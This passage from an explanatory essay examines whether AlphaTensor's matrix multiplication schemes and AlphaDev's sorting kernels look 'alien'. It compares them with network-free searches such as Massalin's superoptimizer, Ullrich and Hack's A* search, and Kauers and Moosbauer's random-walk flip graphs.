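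The schemes AlphaTensor found are also more cluttered. Strassen's scheme has 36 non-zero coefficients, 12 for entries of A, 12 for entries of B and 12 for the answer. Applied twice, it has 3 × 12² = 432. AlphaTensor's schemes have between 455 and 636, so every one has more terms than the scheme people already had. More terms generally mean more additions, which this objective ignores. Much of what a reader finds odd here could be clutter that the scoring never penalised, like the useless mirrors in the gravitational-wave detectors.

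AlphaTensor was also not set up to limit rounding errors, and its schemes vary widely in accuracy. Computers store most numbers only approximately, and a scheme can make the resulting errors grow. On a standard measure of how large they can get, where lower is better, Strassen's scheme applied twice scores 144, while AlphaTensor's schemes range from 136 to 1,046. Its best scheme is slightly more accurate than Strassen's, but some are so much less accurate that a numerical analyst would probably discard them.

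AlphaTensor's search method can also add clutter. In nearly all its games, it worked on the table after one of about 100,000 random changes of basis, which rewrite the problem in terms of new quantities that are mixtures of the old ones. If one of the new quantities is p = a₁₁ + a₁₂, a product that involves only p looks simple during the game but involves a₁₁ + a₁₂ once translated back. The translation never changes the number of multiplications, so a scheme that is compact in one basis can be longer in another and still get the same score.

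The coefficients are direct evidence of this effect. AlphaTensor could choose only from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, yet some of its finished schemes contain −3 and −4, which appeared when the schemes were converted back to the original basis. The designers chose changes of basis that keep all coefficients as integers, partly to limit numerical error. Without random bases, AlphaTensor reached only 58 multiplications. Using different bases makes the games more varied, and a solution in any basis solves the original problem.

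The short list of allowed coefficients excludes any scheme that needs a coefficient of ½, even one that might seem natural to a person. It also keeps AlphaTensor's schemes similar in style to many published ones, including Strassen's and Laderman's, which use only −1, 0 and 1. It is unclear whether this restriction makes the results look more or less human.

People can use AlphaTensor's schemes without understanding them. Fawzi and colleagues combined its small schemes into larger ones by the familiar method of treating matrices as arrangements of blocks, as in the repeated use of Strassen's scheme. For 9 × 9 matrices, they started from a 15-product scheme that AlphaTensor had found for multiplying a 2 × 3 matrix by a 3 × 3 matrix. They padded some blocks with zeros, and each of the 15 products became a smaller matrix multiplication. Nine of these take 40 multiplications each and six take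 23 each, for a total of 498. In this way they improved the best known count for more than 70 larger sizes.

### Fewest multiplications in mod-2 arithmetic

The second objective is also to use as few multiplications as possible, but in mod-2 arithmetic. For 18 of the 20 sizes, AlphaTensor's best algorithms used as many multiplications as in ordinary arithmetic. The two exceptions were 4 × 4 matrices, which took 47 multiplications instead of 49, and 5 × 5 matrices, which took 96 instead of 98.

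A small example shows how mod-2 arithmetic can save a multiplication. Take the expression

x₁(y₂ + y₃) + x₂(y₁ + y₃) + x₃(y₁ + y₂).

As written it uses three products. Now compare it with

(x₁ + x₃)(y₂ + y₃) + (x₂ + x₃)(y₁ + y₃),

which uses two. Multiplied out, the second expression contains the same six terms as the first, plus x₃y₃ twice. In ordinary arithmetic the extra 2x₃y₃ makes it wrong. If all six variables are 1, for instance, the first expression gives 6 and the second gives 8. In mod-2 arithmetic 2 equals 0, so the extra term vanishes, and 6 and 8 are both 0.

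In ordinary arithmetic, no formula can compute the first expression with only two products. Its coefficients form a grid with a row for each x and a column for each y. The rows are 0 1 1, 1 0 1 and 1 1 0. For a single expression of this kind, the smallest possible number of products is the number of independent rows, meaning rows that cannot be built from the others. All three rows are independent in ordinary arithmetic, so three products are needed. In mod-2 arithmetic, the first two rows add up to 1 1 2, which equals 1 1 0, the third row. That leaves two independent rows, so two products are enough.

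In an online discussion of AlphaTensor, one reader expected mod-2 arithmetic to allow "crazier algorithms" that work "by coincidence". The two-product formula above gives some idea of what that could mean. It doesn't look as if it should work until the unwanted term appears twice and cancels. Someone used to ordinary arithmetic who checks a mod-2 scheme will keep finding such leftover terms. The apparent coincidence occurs because two equal terms add to zero in mod-2 arithmetic, whatever procedure found the formula.

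Fawzi and colleagues tried to carry the improvement over to ordinary arithmetic. The 47-multiplication schemes rely on 1 + 1 = 0 to cancel unwanted terms, so the researchers looked for a way to make those terms cancel by turning each coefficient of 1 into either 1 or −1, leaving the schemes otherwise unchanged. A logic-solving program proved that no choice of signs works for any of AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication schemes, or for its 96-multiplication schemes for 5 × 5 matrices. Other schemes with 47 multiplications might still exist in ordinary arithmetic.

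*GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F2* (Medley, Gokul and colleagues, 2026) reports that the record for 4 × 4 matrices in mod-2 arithmetic was still 47 multiplications in 2026. The paper's program, a random walk with no trained part, starts from the textbook method and reaches 47 in an average of 40 to 78 seconds on one graphics chip, depending on the version. Fawzi had told Communications of the ACM that it would not be possible to find the interesting algorithms "with uninformed search". That may be true of unguided play in AlphaTensor's game, where most sequences of moves never reach a correct algorithm. The random walk avoids this difficulty by moving only between correct schemes, and its results show that reaching 47 does not require a learned guide.

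Mod-2 arithmetic also made AlphaTensor's search easier, which complicates the comparison. A move for 4 × 4 matrices consists of 48 coefficients. With five allowed values there are 5⁴⁸ possible moves, or about 4 × 10³³, and with only 0 and 1 there are 2⁴⁸, or about 3 × 10¹⁴. AlphaTensor may have got further partly because it had far fewer moves to consider. The impossible signs show that the schemes it found depend on mod-2 arithmetic, but we can't tell from them how well the same system would do in ordinary arithmetic with an equally small choice of moves.

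The practice puzzles also differed between ordinary arithmetic, where on average 80 per cent of their coefficients were zero, and mod-2 arithmetic, where only half were. A network trained on denser puzzles may well produce denser moves, whatever the objective.

Training could determine whether AlphaTensor reached the record. In mod-2 arithmetic, a network trained on every size up to 5 × 5 found a scheme with 47 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices, while a network trained only on 4 × 4 matrices got no lower than 49. To examine one of the successful runs more closely, the team trained a new network from scratch and included solutions to two smaller problems among its practice examples: 3 × 3 times 3 × 4, and 3 × 4 times 4 × 4. It soon found 47 again, but it did not when the team supplied solutions to only one of the two problems.

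Here the objective and the allowed moves stayed the same, and the difference came from what the network had learned. This suggests that it learned something from smaller cases that it could use in a larger one, though exactly what is unknown. Mathematicians also work up from smaller cases, so the result gives no particular reason to call the process alien.

### Shortest running time on a chip

For the third objective, the team kept the cost of one point per multiplication and added a bonus for speed at the end of a successful game. The bonus is

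5 × (time for Strassen's scheme applied twice ÷ time for the new scheme − 0.8).

A scheme with 49 multiplications that runs as fast as Strassen's gets a bonus of 5 × 0.2 = 1, for a total score of −48. If it is faster by a ratio of 1.1, the total is −47.5. A scheme with 50 multiplications would need a ratio of 1.2 to get back to −48. The objective therefore combines speed and multiplication count, with a heavy weight on each multiplication. As this weighting would suggest, the fast scheme that Fawzi and colleagues describe still has 49 multiplications.

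The researchers measured speed on two chips used in machine learning, Nvidia's V100 graphics processor and Google's TPU v2. Each test multiplied two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices. AlphaTensor's scheme divided each matrix into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, and the chip's usual software multiplied the 2,048 × 2,048 blocks. A compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chip, prepared every candidate algorithm automatically.

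The V100 changes its clock speed as it runs, which makes precise timing difficult. With ordinary methods, the measured advantage of one scheme over Strassen's varied from 4 to 11.6 per cent. The team therefore timed the new scheme and Strassen's in turn and used the ratio of the two times. They also tested the most promising schemes on up to 17 machines.

*Optimizing Matrix Multiplication*, a summary of the work, reports a median gain over the usual software of 8.5 per cent on the V100 and 10.3 per cent on the TPU. Part of this gain was available without AlphaTensor, since applying Strassen's scheme twice was already faster than the same software by about 4 per cent on the V100 and 6.6 per cent on the TPU. Google DeepMind advertised gains of 10 to 20 per cent, but on the TPU most of the higher figures come from larger matrices.

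The fast schemes use more additions than Strassen's scheme applied twice, so they look worse on paper. But the compiler can fuse several operations into one, so the chip does not have to store and reload millions of numbers between additions. Fawzi and colleagues found that the operations in AlphaTensor's schemes happened to suit the way this compiler groups its work. The extra additions then take little time. A reader who knew only the formulas could not tell why they were chosen, because the reason lies in the compiler and the chip.

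The schemes AlphaTensor found when its objective counted only multiplications also had more terms than Strassen's, so the extra additions alone are poor evidence that the speed objective changed anything. A more informative test is to take a scheme tuned for one setting and try it in another.

Fawzi and colleagues tuned schemes for each of the two chips, and schemes tuned for one did not perform as well on the other. They also tuned two schemes for the same TPU, one for matrices of size 8,192 and one for size 16,384. The table gives some of the gains they measured over the usual software.

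| Matrix size | Strassen's scheme applied twice | Scheme tuned for 8,192 | Scheme tuned for 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 6.6% | 10.3% | 9.0% |
| 12,288 | 8.9% | 13.9% | 13.0% |
| 16,384 | 7.2% | 11.2% | 13.5% |
| 20,480 | 8.4% | 13.9% | 15.8% |

Each scheme is faster than the other at the size it was tuned for. Both use the same chip and arithmetic, so this is AlphaTensor's cleanest comparison of objectives. The differences of 1.3 and 2.3 percentage points are larger than the noise in the timings. But with only one scheme for each size, we can't tell how much two training runs with the same objective would differ. Both schemes also beat Strassen's at every size in the table, so most of the improvement did not depend on tuning for a particular size.

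These tests compare speed, which is only indirectly related to how a scheme looks. They show that the details of an objective can affect which of many correct schemes ranks highest. Nobody seems to have asked readers whether the schemes tuned for speed look stranger than the others, or even whether they can tell the two kinds apart.

### What changed along with the objective

When the team added running time to the score, they kept the rules of the game but changed the network. They gave it two extra outputs to predict the speed bonus and an extra input listing all the moves so far. They added the list because two schemes can lead to the same remaining table and still run at different speeds. They left the bonus off until late in training because the early schemes had too many multiplications to be worth timing.

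The team timed only schemes from games in the ordinary basis, because they had not found the other bases helpful for this purpose. This restriction might partly explain any difference in form between a scheme tuned for speed and one with the fewest multiplications. The comparison between chips also varied the number format, from 32-bit on the V100 to 16-bit on the TPU, so a scheme could suit one chip's number format as well as its circuits.

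A stricter test would change only the objective, keep the network, practice puzzles, bases and allowed coefficients the same, and repeat each training run several times. Differences between objectives could then be compared with the variation between runs with the same objective. Without these controls, a difference between two schemes may come from the objective, the training or chance.

In one comparison, the objective stayed fixed. Fawzi and colleagues trained one network on ordinary arithmetic alone and another on both ordinary and mod-2 arithmetic, then compared the schemes each found in ordinary arithmetic. The two networks reached the same numbers of multiplications but found a different mix of schemes. When thousands of schemes tie for the best score under the objective, what a network was trained on can affect which ones people see.

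## Sorting programs found with and without a neural network

Nobody knows how many schemes tie for the best score in AlphaTensor's game, so it is hard to tell whether the ones it found are typical. Small sorting kernels are easier to study. For a fixed set of instructions, researchers have listed every shortest program that sorts three numbers without using a neural network. We can therefore compare AlphaDev's kernel with every other kernel of the same length.

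### A superoptimizer from 1987

People were searching for the shortest machine programs long before AlphaDev. In 1987, Massalin described the program that gave superoptimizers their name. Without any trained part, it tried every program of one instruction, then every program of two, and so on. It ran each one on some test inputs and kept those that gave the right answers.

One of the superoptimizer's best-known finds is a program that computes the sign of a whole number x, giving 1 if x is positive, 0 if it is zero and −1 if it is negative. Most people would write this as two comparisons, with jumps to different parts of the code. The superoptimizer's version has four instructions, with no comparisons or jumps. It uses a second register, s, whose starting value doesn't matter. It also uses the carry, a single bit that becomes 1 when an addition overflows or a subtraction has to borrow.

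| Instruction | x = 5 | x = 0 | x = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add x to itself | carry 0 | carry 0 | carry 1 |
| Subtract s and the carry from s | s = 0, carry 0 | s = 0, carry 0 | s = −1, carry 1 |
| Subtract x and the carry from zero | carry 1 | carry 0 | carry 1 |
| Add s and the carry to s | s = 1 | s = 0 | s = −1 |

Processors mark a negative number with a 1 in its top bit. Doubling x moves that bit into the carry, so the carry is 1 only if x was negative. Subtracting both s and the carry from s then leaves −1 for a negative x and 0 otherwise, whatever s held before. The third instruction matters only for its carry, which is 1 unless x was zero. The last instruction combines the two results.

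A reader might take "s minus s" for a mistake, as they might the line missing from AlphaDev's kernel. Massalin found this program by plain enumeration. It looks odd because Massalin wanted the fewest instructions and this processor has versions of add and subtract that include the carry.

Enumeration soon becomes too slow because, with 64 possible instructions, each extra line multiplies the number of programs by 64. A search for longer programs has to skip most of them, and either a trained network or rules written by people can decide which to skip.

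### How AlphaDev builds a program

AlphaDev's game starts with an empty program, and each move adds one instruction to the end. Before each move, AlphaDev receives the program so far and the values left in the registers and memory after it runs on a set of test inputs. One part of its neural network processes the instructions and another the values. The network then produces candidate next instructions and an estimate of the final score, and both guide a tree search like AlphaTensor's.

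The score has a correctness part and a speed part. The correctness part compares the program's outputs with the properly sorted test inputs. For speed, Mankowitz and colleagues either penalised each extra instruction or used measured latency. Unlike AlphaTensor, whose completed games are always correct schemes, AlphaDev can finish with a program that doesn't sort, and a single wrong instruction can make an otherwise correct program fail.

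The team also ruled out some moves in advance. AlphaDev had to read memory locations in order and start using registers in order. It could not make two comparisons in a row, because the second would erase the result of the first. These rules excluded faulty programs and programs that differed from others only in which registers held which values.

When AlphaDev searched for the shortest programs, its program for sorting three values was one instruction shorter than the human benchmark, and its program for five values was four instructions shorter (42 against 46). Its program for four values matched the benchmark at 28 instructions.

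### The instruction it saved

Mankowitz and colleagues describe the copy missing from the three-value kernel in terms of minimums. A, B and C are the values after the opening step, which puts B and C in order. The usual code puts min(A, B, C) in first place. AlphaDev's code computes only min(A, B), because B is never larger than C. If A is 5, B is 2 and C is 7, both expressions give 2. Without the opening step, B could be 7 and C 2, and the shorter expression would give 5 instead of 2.

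AlphaDev found a similar saving in code for sorting eight values. Part of the usual code computes max(B, min(A, C, D)), but earlier steps ensure that D is at least as large as min(A, C), so the code can leave D out of the minimum.

The saving is easy to explain, but existing tools had not made it. Ullrich and Hack point out that the usual compiler methods for removing copies can't do it. A compiler would have to show that two different expressions built from minimums and maximums always agree. A search can skip that step and test whether the shorter program works on all six orderings of three numbers. AlphaDev may have learned something about values that are already in order, but the saved instruction is not evidence that it did.

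### Sorting up to four values

Some sorting routines must accept lists of different lengths. The human benchmark for lists of up to four values checks the length and then runs separate code for two, three or four values. AlphaDev's version also has separate code for two values. For longer lists, it sorts the first three values and then checks whether there is a fourth. If there is, it inserts the fourth with a routine that is simpler because the first three are already in order.

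When AlphaDev optimized for program length, its program of this kind had 37 instructions, compared with 66 in the benchmark. Mankowitz and colleagues call the approach "completely different", and it is a larger change than leaving out a copy. But it is also familiar, since people often add one more card to a hand they have already sorted. The benchmark is easier to read because it has separate code for each input length, but AlphaDev's score gave no credit for readability.

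### Why length stood in for latency

The team wanted fast programs, but timing a program is noisy and much slower than counting its instructions. They timed candidates on ten machines during training and on 100 afterwards. They used the fifth percentile of the measurements, close to the fastest, because most disturbances only make a program slower.

In branch-free code, the processor executes every instruction on every run, so a longer program usually takes longer. Mankowitz and colleagues checked this by timing correct programs of various lengths. The correlation between length and running time (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship) was 1.00 for programs that sort three or four values and 0.98 for programs that sort five.

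Shorter programs are not reliably faster when they contain branches, because each run skips some of the code. The correlation between length and latency fell to 0.65 for lists of up to three values and was −0.02 for up to four. For up to five it was −0.68, so longer programs tended to be faster. For these routines the team also used latency as the objective. AlphaDev's network learned to predict latency, and the team had to time fewer than 0.002 per cent of the programs AlphaDev generated. The resulting programs took about 4 to 6 per cent less time than the human benchmarks.

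In one test on a competitive programming problem, AlphaDev produced a program with 29 instructions, while the human solution had 13. The longer program was about 12 per cent faster because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions. Someone who expects good code to be short would probably find it clumsy, and could not see why it was longer without knowing how long each operation takes.

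Even branch-free kernels of the same length can differ widely in speed. Ullrich and Hack timed all the shortest three-value kernels they had found, and the times on the same test ranged from 5.8 to 10.9 milliseconds. One reason is that some instructions take longer than others. A modern processor can often make a plain copy by relabelling its registers, with almost no computation, although the instruction still takes up space and has to be decoded. The instruction that AlphaDev saved is a copy of this kind. A programmer who cared only about running time might never have looked for that saving, but an objective that counts instructions gives it the same weight as any other.

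This also helps explain the large gains that DeepMind advertised. Mankowitz and Michi report that the new routines made a widely used sorting library up to 70 per cent faster on short sequences, far more than saving one instruction in 18 could account for. AlphaDev saved no instructions in the routine for four values, yet in tests by Mankowitz and colleagues the new routine took 57 to 75 per cent less time than the library's old one. This suggests that most of the gain came from avoiding branches, which human-written sorting networks (fixed sequences of compare-and-swap steps) could already do. For five values, the team gave the library a 43-instruction program instead of their shortest one, which had 42, because the longer program led to faster C++ code.

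### The same kernels without a network

At a compiler conference in March 2025, Ullrich and Hack presented a way to search for the same kernels without a neural network. The search keeps a table of what the registers hold for every ordering of the inputs. For three values, the table starts with six rows, one for each ordering of 1, 2 and 3. Adding an instruction to the program changes all the rows, and the program is finished when every row reads 1, 2, 3.

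The search needs some way of telling which unfinished programs are promising. The most useful measure of progress turned out to be the number of different orderings left in the table. In the usual kernel, for example, putting the last two values in order reduces the six orderings to three:

- 1, 2, 3
- 2, 1, 3
- 3, 1, 2

Putting the first and last values in order turns 3, 1, 2 into 2, 1, 3, which leaves two orderings. Putting the first two values in order leaves one. The search therefore gives priority to programs with few orderings left. It follows a standard method called A*, which combines the work done so far with an estimate of the work remaining.

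Besides merging partial programs that do the same thing, and dropping any that have erased an input, the search uses two further rules to save work:

- Before starting, it works out the fewest instructions that would sort each row by itself. If any row needs more than the number remaining, it abandons the program. A row that reads 2, 1, 3, with nothing useful in the spare register, needs three copies to swap the first two values, so there is no point in continuing with only two instructions left.
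- It compares each program with the best one that is an instruction shorter. If the program has more than k times as many orderings left, the search drops it. This rule can discard good programs. With k = 2, all the shortest three-value kernels survived, and with k = 1.5, only 838 did. The fastest setting is k = 1.

The table compares the fastest setting with the figures that Ullrich and Hack give for AlphaDev.

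| Values to sort | Time without a network | AlphaDev's reported time | States examined without a network | States examined by AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97 milliseconds | 6 minutes | 7,000 | 400,000 |
| 4 | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes | 70,000 | 1 million |
| 5 | 11 minutes | about 1,050 minutes | 6 million | 6 million |

These times come from very different hardware. The new search ran on one ordinary machine, while AlphaDev used up to 16 cores of Google's specialised chips for training and up to 512 more processes to play games. Ullrich and Hack could not rerun AlphaDev because Mankowitz and colleagues had not released its full code, only pseudocode, the code for the networks and the training settings. AlphaDev also had to learn from scratch how instructions lead to sorted numbers, whereas the new search began with rules its designers had already worked out.

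The two searches may not have found equally short programs for sorting five values. Ullrich and Hack report a shortest length of about 33 instructions, not counting loads and stores. Adding five loads and five stores makes 43, one more than AlphaDev's best.

The results for three values are easier to compare because Ullrich and Hack print one of their kernels. It orders a and c, then compares b with the larger of the two and then with the smaller. The last step omits a copy because b is still in the required register. AlphaDev's kernel uses the same logic with a and b exchanged. None of the rules used in the search encodes this saving.

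The same trick appeared when Ullrich and Hack let the search use instructions, available on some processors, that compute the minimum or maximum of two values in a single step. With these instructions, the usual three-value kernel has nine lines. The search found one with eight, again by leaving out the last copy. The new kernel took 4.6 milliseconds on the speed test, compared with 5.8 for the fastest kernel of AlphaDev's kind and 6.7 for AlphaDev's own. People choose the instructions before the search starts, and here that choice saved more time than picking the best of all the shortest kernels would have saved over AlphaDev's.

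### One kernel out of 5,602

Ullrich and Hack found 5,602 shortest kernels for sorting three values. A general-purpose constraint solver, which takes a description of the problem and uses logic to look for solutions, found the same number in 13 minutes. The figure is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of their search.

Most of the kernels are similar. They use only 23 different combinations of instructions, an average of more than 240 kernels per combination, and those with the same combination differ in the order of their lines or in which registers they use. For four values, the search found more than 2.2 million kernels of 20 instructions, with 63 combinations. The true number may be higher, because the search used the shortcut k = 1. A separate search without this shortcut took two weeks to prove that 19 instructions are not enough. The proof covers only programs made of copies, comparisons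 and conditional copies. Neri had already written shorter three-value programs by hand with other instructions, so such a limit depends on the instruction set.

AlphaDev's published kernel is therefore one of a large set. Every kernel in the set is one line shorter than the usual kernel, and any search that reaches the minimum length will return one of them, so the missing line is not evidence of how AlphaDev works. Only features that vary within the set, such as the order of the lines, could be evidence of that. If AlphaDev ran many times and kept returning the same kind of kernel, that would suggest a bias in its network, its training or its move rules. Mankowitz and colleagues report that it found several optimal solutions, but not how often it returned each kind.

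Optimal programs may be "very inhuman", as the engineer quoted earlier thought, but some are much more so than others. AlphaDev's kernel has one of the more conventional mixes of instructions. Not counting loads and stores, the usual version has three comparisons, six conditional copies and three plain copies, and AlphaDev's has the same mix with one fewer plain copy. The slowest kernel in the set has three comparisons, eight conditional copies and no plain copies.

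AlphaDev's kernel came 1,494th in the speed test, behind more than a quarter of the programs tested, and was about 15 per cent slower than the fastest. Inside quicksort, a larger sorting routine, the gap was less than 4 per cent. A search that counts only instructions does not select for speed, so an average rank is unsurprising.

The objective also leaves the order of the instructions unspecified. AlphaDev's kernel loads one value from memory twice and loads the third only after ordering the other two. A person would probably load all three at the start. For five values, Ullrich and Hack moved the loads in AlphaDev's program to the beginning and the stores to the end, and the program ran faster.

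AlphaDev's longer programs contain lines that do nothing. Mankowitz and colleagues list an 18-instruction program that copies a value into a register and never uses it again. Another, with 19 instructions, loads a value and overwrites it in the next line. A reader might spend a long time looking for the purpose of such lines. The 17-instruction program has none because there is no room for them.

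### Where the simpler searches fail

AlphaDev examined about 400,000 states in its search for a program to sort three values. There are about 7 × 10¹⁹ possible eleven-line programs for this task, or some 180 trillion for each state examined. If AlphaDev had picked 400,000 programs at random, its chance of finding one of the shortest kernels would have been far below one in a million. So the learned guide, the score for partly sorted outputs and the move rules must together have steered the search very effectively.

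Ullrich and Hack also tried Stoke, an existing superoptimizer that makes random changes to programs. It never found a correct kernel for three values when it started from nothing, and it failed to reach the shortest length when it started from a correct program. Most of the general-purpose solvers also failed on three values. The exceptions included a planning program that took 3.5 seconds and a logic solver that took 25 minutes. The constraint solver that confirmed the count of 5,602 found one kernel in less than a second. None of these methods found a kernel for four values, even with a week on a larger computer.

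The successful search also relied on rules devised by people who understood sorting. With duplicates removed but no measure of progress, it took 219 seconds for three values. Adding the count of remaining orderings cut this to 1.7 seconds, and the full set of rules cut it to 97 milliseconds. Ullrich and Hack could also study AlphaDev's results first, including the program lengths it had reached. AlphaDev had its own human-made rules, but they contained much less information about what counts as progress in sorting.

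The new search's speed advantage over AlphaDev shrinks as the number of values to sort grows. It was about 3,700 times faster for three values, about 740 times for four, and about 95 times for five. With five values, it examined as many states as AlphaDev did. Ullrich and Hack stopped at five because a table for six values needs 720 rows, and checking every row soon becomes impractical.

A variant of AlphaDev went further, saving three instructions for six values, two for seven and one for eight, though it learned from correct but less efficient programs that Mankowitz and colleagues supplied. They also proved that certain programs will sort any numbers if they can sort every list of zeros and ones, and limited the search to those programs. For six values, this cut the number of tests from 4,683 to 64. The limit matters because programs outside it can pass the same tests and still be wrong.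 One 26-instruction program sorts every four-item list of zeros and ones but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1.

### AlphaDev without its network

The fairest test of what a neural network adds to the search would remove the network and keep everything else the same. Mankowitz and colleagues came close to this with AlphaDev-S, a superoptimizer that makes random changes to a program. It used the same instructions, move rules and correctness checks as AlphaDev, and scored programs on a combination of correctness and length.

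Starting with an empty program, AlphaDev-S never found a sorting kernel. When the team gave it a correct program that was already close to the shortest, it matched AlphaDev's lengths for three, four and five values. By the figures that Ullrich and Hack cite, it was also faster, taking 0.4 seconds, 0.6 seconds and about 345 minutes. Random changes can manage the small step from a good human kernel to AlphaDev's, but starting from nothing is much harder, and in this comparison only the version with a network succeeded.

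Stoke failed to make that small step for three values, although it works in much the same way as AlphaDev-S, a version of the method that the team had adapted and tuned for sorting. This is a reason for caution about all the failures above, since a method that fails in one set-up may succeed after someone adjusts it.

The network mattered most in programs with branches. AlphaDev-S found nothing there when it started from an empty program, and when it started from a good human program, its results were still slower than AlphaDev's. The figures given earlier, 31 trillion programs against 12 million, come from these tasks. Timing each change would have taken AlphaDev-S too long, so it searched for short programs and the team timed them afterwards. Length is a poor guide to speed in programs with branches, so part of AlphaDev's lead could come from having a better objective.

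Ullrich and Hack's search has no instructions for jumping, so it cannot find the routine that sorts three values before checking for a fourth. For programs with jumps, nobody has yet shown that a search without a network, starting from an empty program, can match AlphaDev. Nobody knows what AlphaDev's network learned that helped it, either. It could be something like the count of remaining orderings, which is easy to explain, or a measure that no person has thought of.

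### A learned search for Shellsort

A more recent study might have helped to separate the neural network's effect from that of the rest of the search. Shellsort is an old method that sorts items far apart in a list before neighbours, using a decreasing series of distances called gaps. Its speed depends on which gaps the programmer chooses. In *A New Gap Sequence for Shellsort*, Liu (2026) searched for small programs that generate the gaps. A neural network suggested what kind of edit to make to a program, and the computer ran Shellsort with the new gaps and counted the comparisons and moves.

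Five separate searches, using a learned guide, tested more than 40,000 different gap rules in total. Although the search space allowed much stranger programs, all five ended with much the same rule, in which each gap is about 2.25 to 2.36 times the one before, rounded down to a whole number. People had been using rules like this for decades, including one by Tokuda with a ratio of 2.25. After Liu adjusted three of the early gaps, the best sequence used fewer operations on average than seven classical ones in tests on large lists, but its lead over Tokuda's and over Ciura's, another established sequence, was less than 0.1 per cent.

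Liu compares the finished sequence with sequences that people designed, but not with any found by a search without the network. The system already chose 35 per cent of its edits at random, to keep the network from narrowing the search too much. Repeating the five searches with every edit chosen at random would show how much the network's suggestions contributed.

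## Matrix schemes found by random walks and numerical optimization

Liu's Shellsort study doesn't include a run that chooses edits purely at random, but researchers have done many such runs for matrix multiplication. Kauers and Moosbauer's random walk searches for the same kind of schemes as AlphaTensor, but without a trained component. If the breadth of the search explains why AlphaTensor's schemes look odd, the random walk should find schemes that use as few multiplications and look just as odd.

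### Flips and reductions

Each product in a scheme multiplies a combination of entries of A by a combination of entries of B, and the scheme adds the result to certain entries of C. Let x and w stand for two combinations of entries of A, and y and z for two combinations of entries of B. Suppose a scheme contains these three products:

- xy, added to c₁₁
- xz, added to c₁₂
- w(y + z), added to c₁₁

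Because xy and xz share the factor x, the program can flip them. It replaces xy with x(y + z), which puts an unwanted xz into c₁₁, and removes the excess by subtracting the second product there:

- x(y + z), added to c₁₁
- xz, added to c₁₂ and subtracted from c₁₁
- w(y + z), added to c₁₁

The scheme still has three products and gives the same answer. But x(y + z) and w(y + z) now share a factor and go to the same entry, so a single product can replace them:

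- (x + w)(y + z), added to c₁₁
- xz, added to c₁₂ and subtracted from c₁₁

This last step is a reduction, and it saves a multiplication. The algebra is simple, but the result already computes an unneeded term and cancels it later, a feature that makes Strassen's scheme look odd.

Kauers and Moosbauer's program makes one random flip after another and applies a reduction whenever the current scheme or one of its neighbours allows one.

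For 2 × 2 matrices in mod-2 arithmetic, they mapped every scheme that a walk can reach from the textbook method. If equivalent schemes are counted as one, there are 272 schemes with 1,183 connections between them, only seven of which are reductions. Strassen's scheme is eight small steps from the textbook method, although Grochow and Moore thought it seemed to come out of thin air.

The map for 3 × 3 matrices is too large to draw. Nearly 600,000 schemes lie exactly four steps from the textbook method, and none of them allows a reduction. But with a limit of ten million steps, more than 95 per cent of random walks got down to 23 products, the number in Laderman's scheme. The program can take 100 million steps within minutes on one computer.

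A random walk has biases too. Kauers and Moosbauer collected about 64,000 schemes with 23 products but missed some of the 17,000 that an earlier search with a logic solver had found. Laderman's scheme has no neighbour with 23 products, so a walk could reach it only through a reduction.

### Two starting points

News of AlphaTensor broke in early October 2022. By 18 October, an update to The Decoder's *Deepmind AlphaTensor record for matrix multiplication held for a good week* (2022) reported that Kauers and Moosbauer had beaten one of its results, cutting the number of products used to multiply 5 × 5 matrices in mod-2 arithmetic from 96 to 95. Their reply, *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z₂⁵ˣ⁵* (2022), takes the name in its title from the initials of AlphaTensor's 13 developers.

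A computer found the scheme by making random changes, yet the blog Computational Complexity (2022) welcomed the result with the words "Nice to see the last word isn't by machine (yet!)". Perhaps the result seemed human because two mathematicians could explain the whole procedure.

This improvement is weak evidence about breadth, because the walk started from AlphaTensor's 96-product scheme and reached 95 within seconds. When Kauers and Moosbauer started from the textbook method, which takes 125 products, they got no lower than 97. A walk that starts from a network's output builds on the network's search, which may have done the hard part by finding a good region to explore.

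Only walks that start from the textbook method test whether a search can work without the network. For these walks, Kauers and Moosbauer kept a pool of 20,000 schemes with the same number of products. They started walks from random members of the pool until they had 20,000 schemes with one product fewer, then repeated the process. They reached 47 products for 4 × 4 matrices, matching AlphaTensor, and 60 for a 4 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 5 matrix, compared with AlphaTensor's 63.

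The 5 × 5 case took another year. In Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023), in *Adaptive Flip Graph Algorithm for Matrix Multiplication*, the plain walk made 100 million steps from the textbook method without saving a single product. The paper adds two rules:

- If the walk has gone 5,000 steps without a reduction, the program splits a product in two. For example, it can replace xy with wy + (x − w)y. The scheme gets longer for a while, but the walk can leave a region that has no more reductions.
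- The walk begins with flips in a small part of the problem, a 2 × 2 multiplication, and the program gradually allows flips in the rest.

Using both rules, Arai and colleagues started from the textbook method and reached a scheme with 94 products on a single processor thread. For 5 × 5 matrices, one pass through the stages could take up to almost six billion steps, and they repeated the stages 100 times. The table compares the number of products in mod-2 arithmetic.

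| Sizes | AlphaTensor | Plain walk from the textbook method | Walk from AlphaTensor's scheme | Walk with added rules, from the textbook method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 times 4 × 4 | 47 | 47 | not tried | 47 |
| 4 × 4 times 4 × 5 | 63 | 60 | not tried | 60 |
| 4 × 5 times 5 × 5 | 76 | 76 | not tried | 73 |
| 5 × 5 times 5 × 5 | 96 | 97 | 95 | 94 |

So at all four sizes, a search without a network did at least as well as AlphaTensor, and its starting point did not come from AlphaTensor. These searches came later, and knowing that 47 was possible may have encouraged people to keep going, but the program itself does not use that knowledge.

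People devised both rules. The second is similar to how AlphaTensor had to train on other matrix sizes before it could reach 47 multiplications. Its network may therefore have learned, among other things, how to build on smaller cases, which Arai and colleagues wrote down as a short rule. This is a guess, because a network and a random walk could use small cases in different ways.

The table compares the schemes only by their number of products. The reply of October 2022 also prints a scheme for 4 × 4 matrices, which shows what such formulas look like. One of its products multiplies the sum of 11 of the 16 entries of A by the sum of two entries of B. Another starts with a sum of ten entries of A. Nobody would write such products by hand without a reason, and these came only from a long series of flips. A random walk can therefore produce the kind of formula that people find alien in AlphaTensor's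 output.

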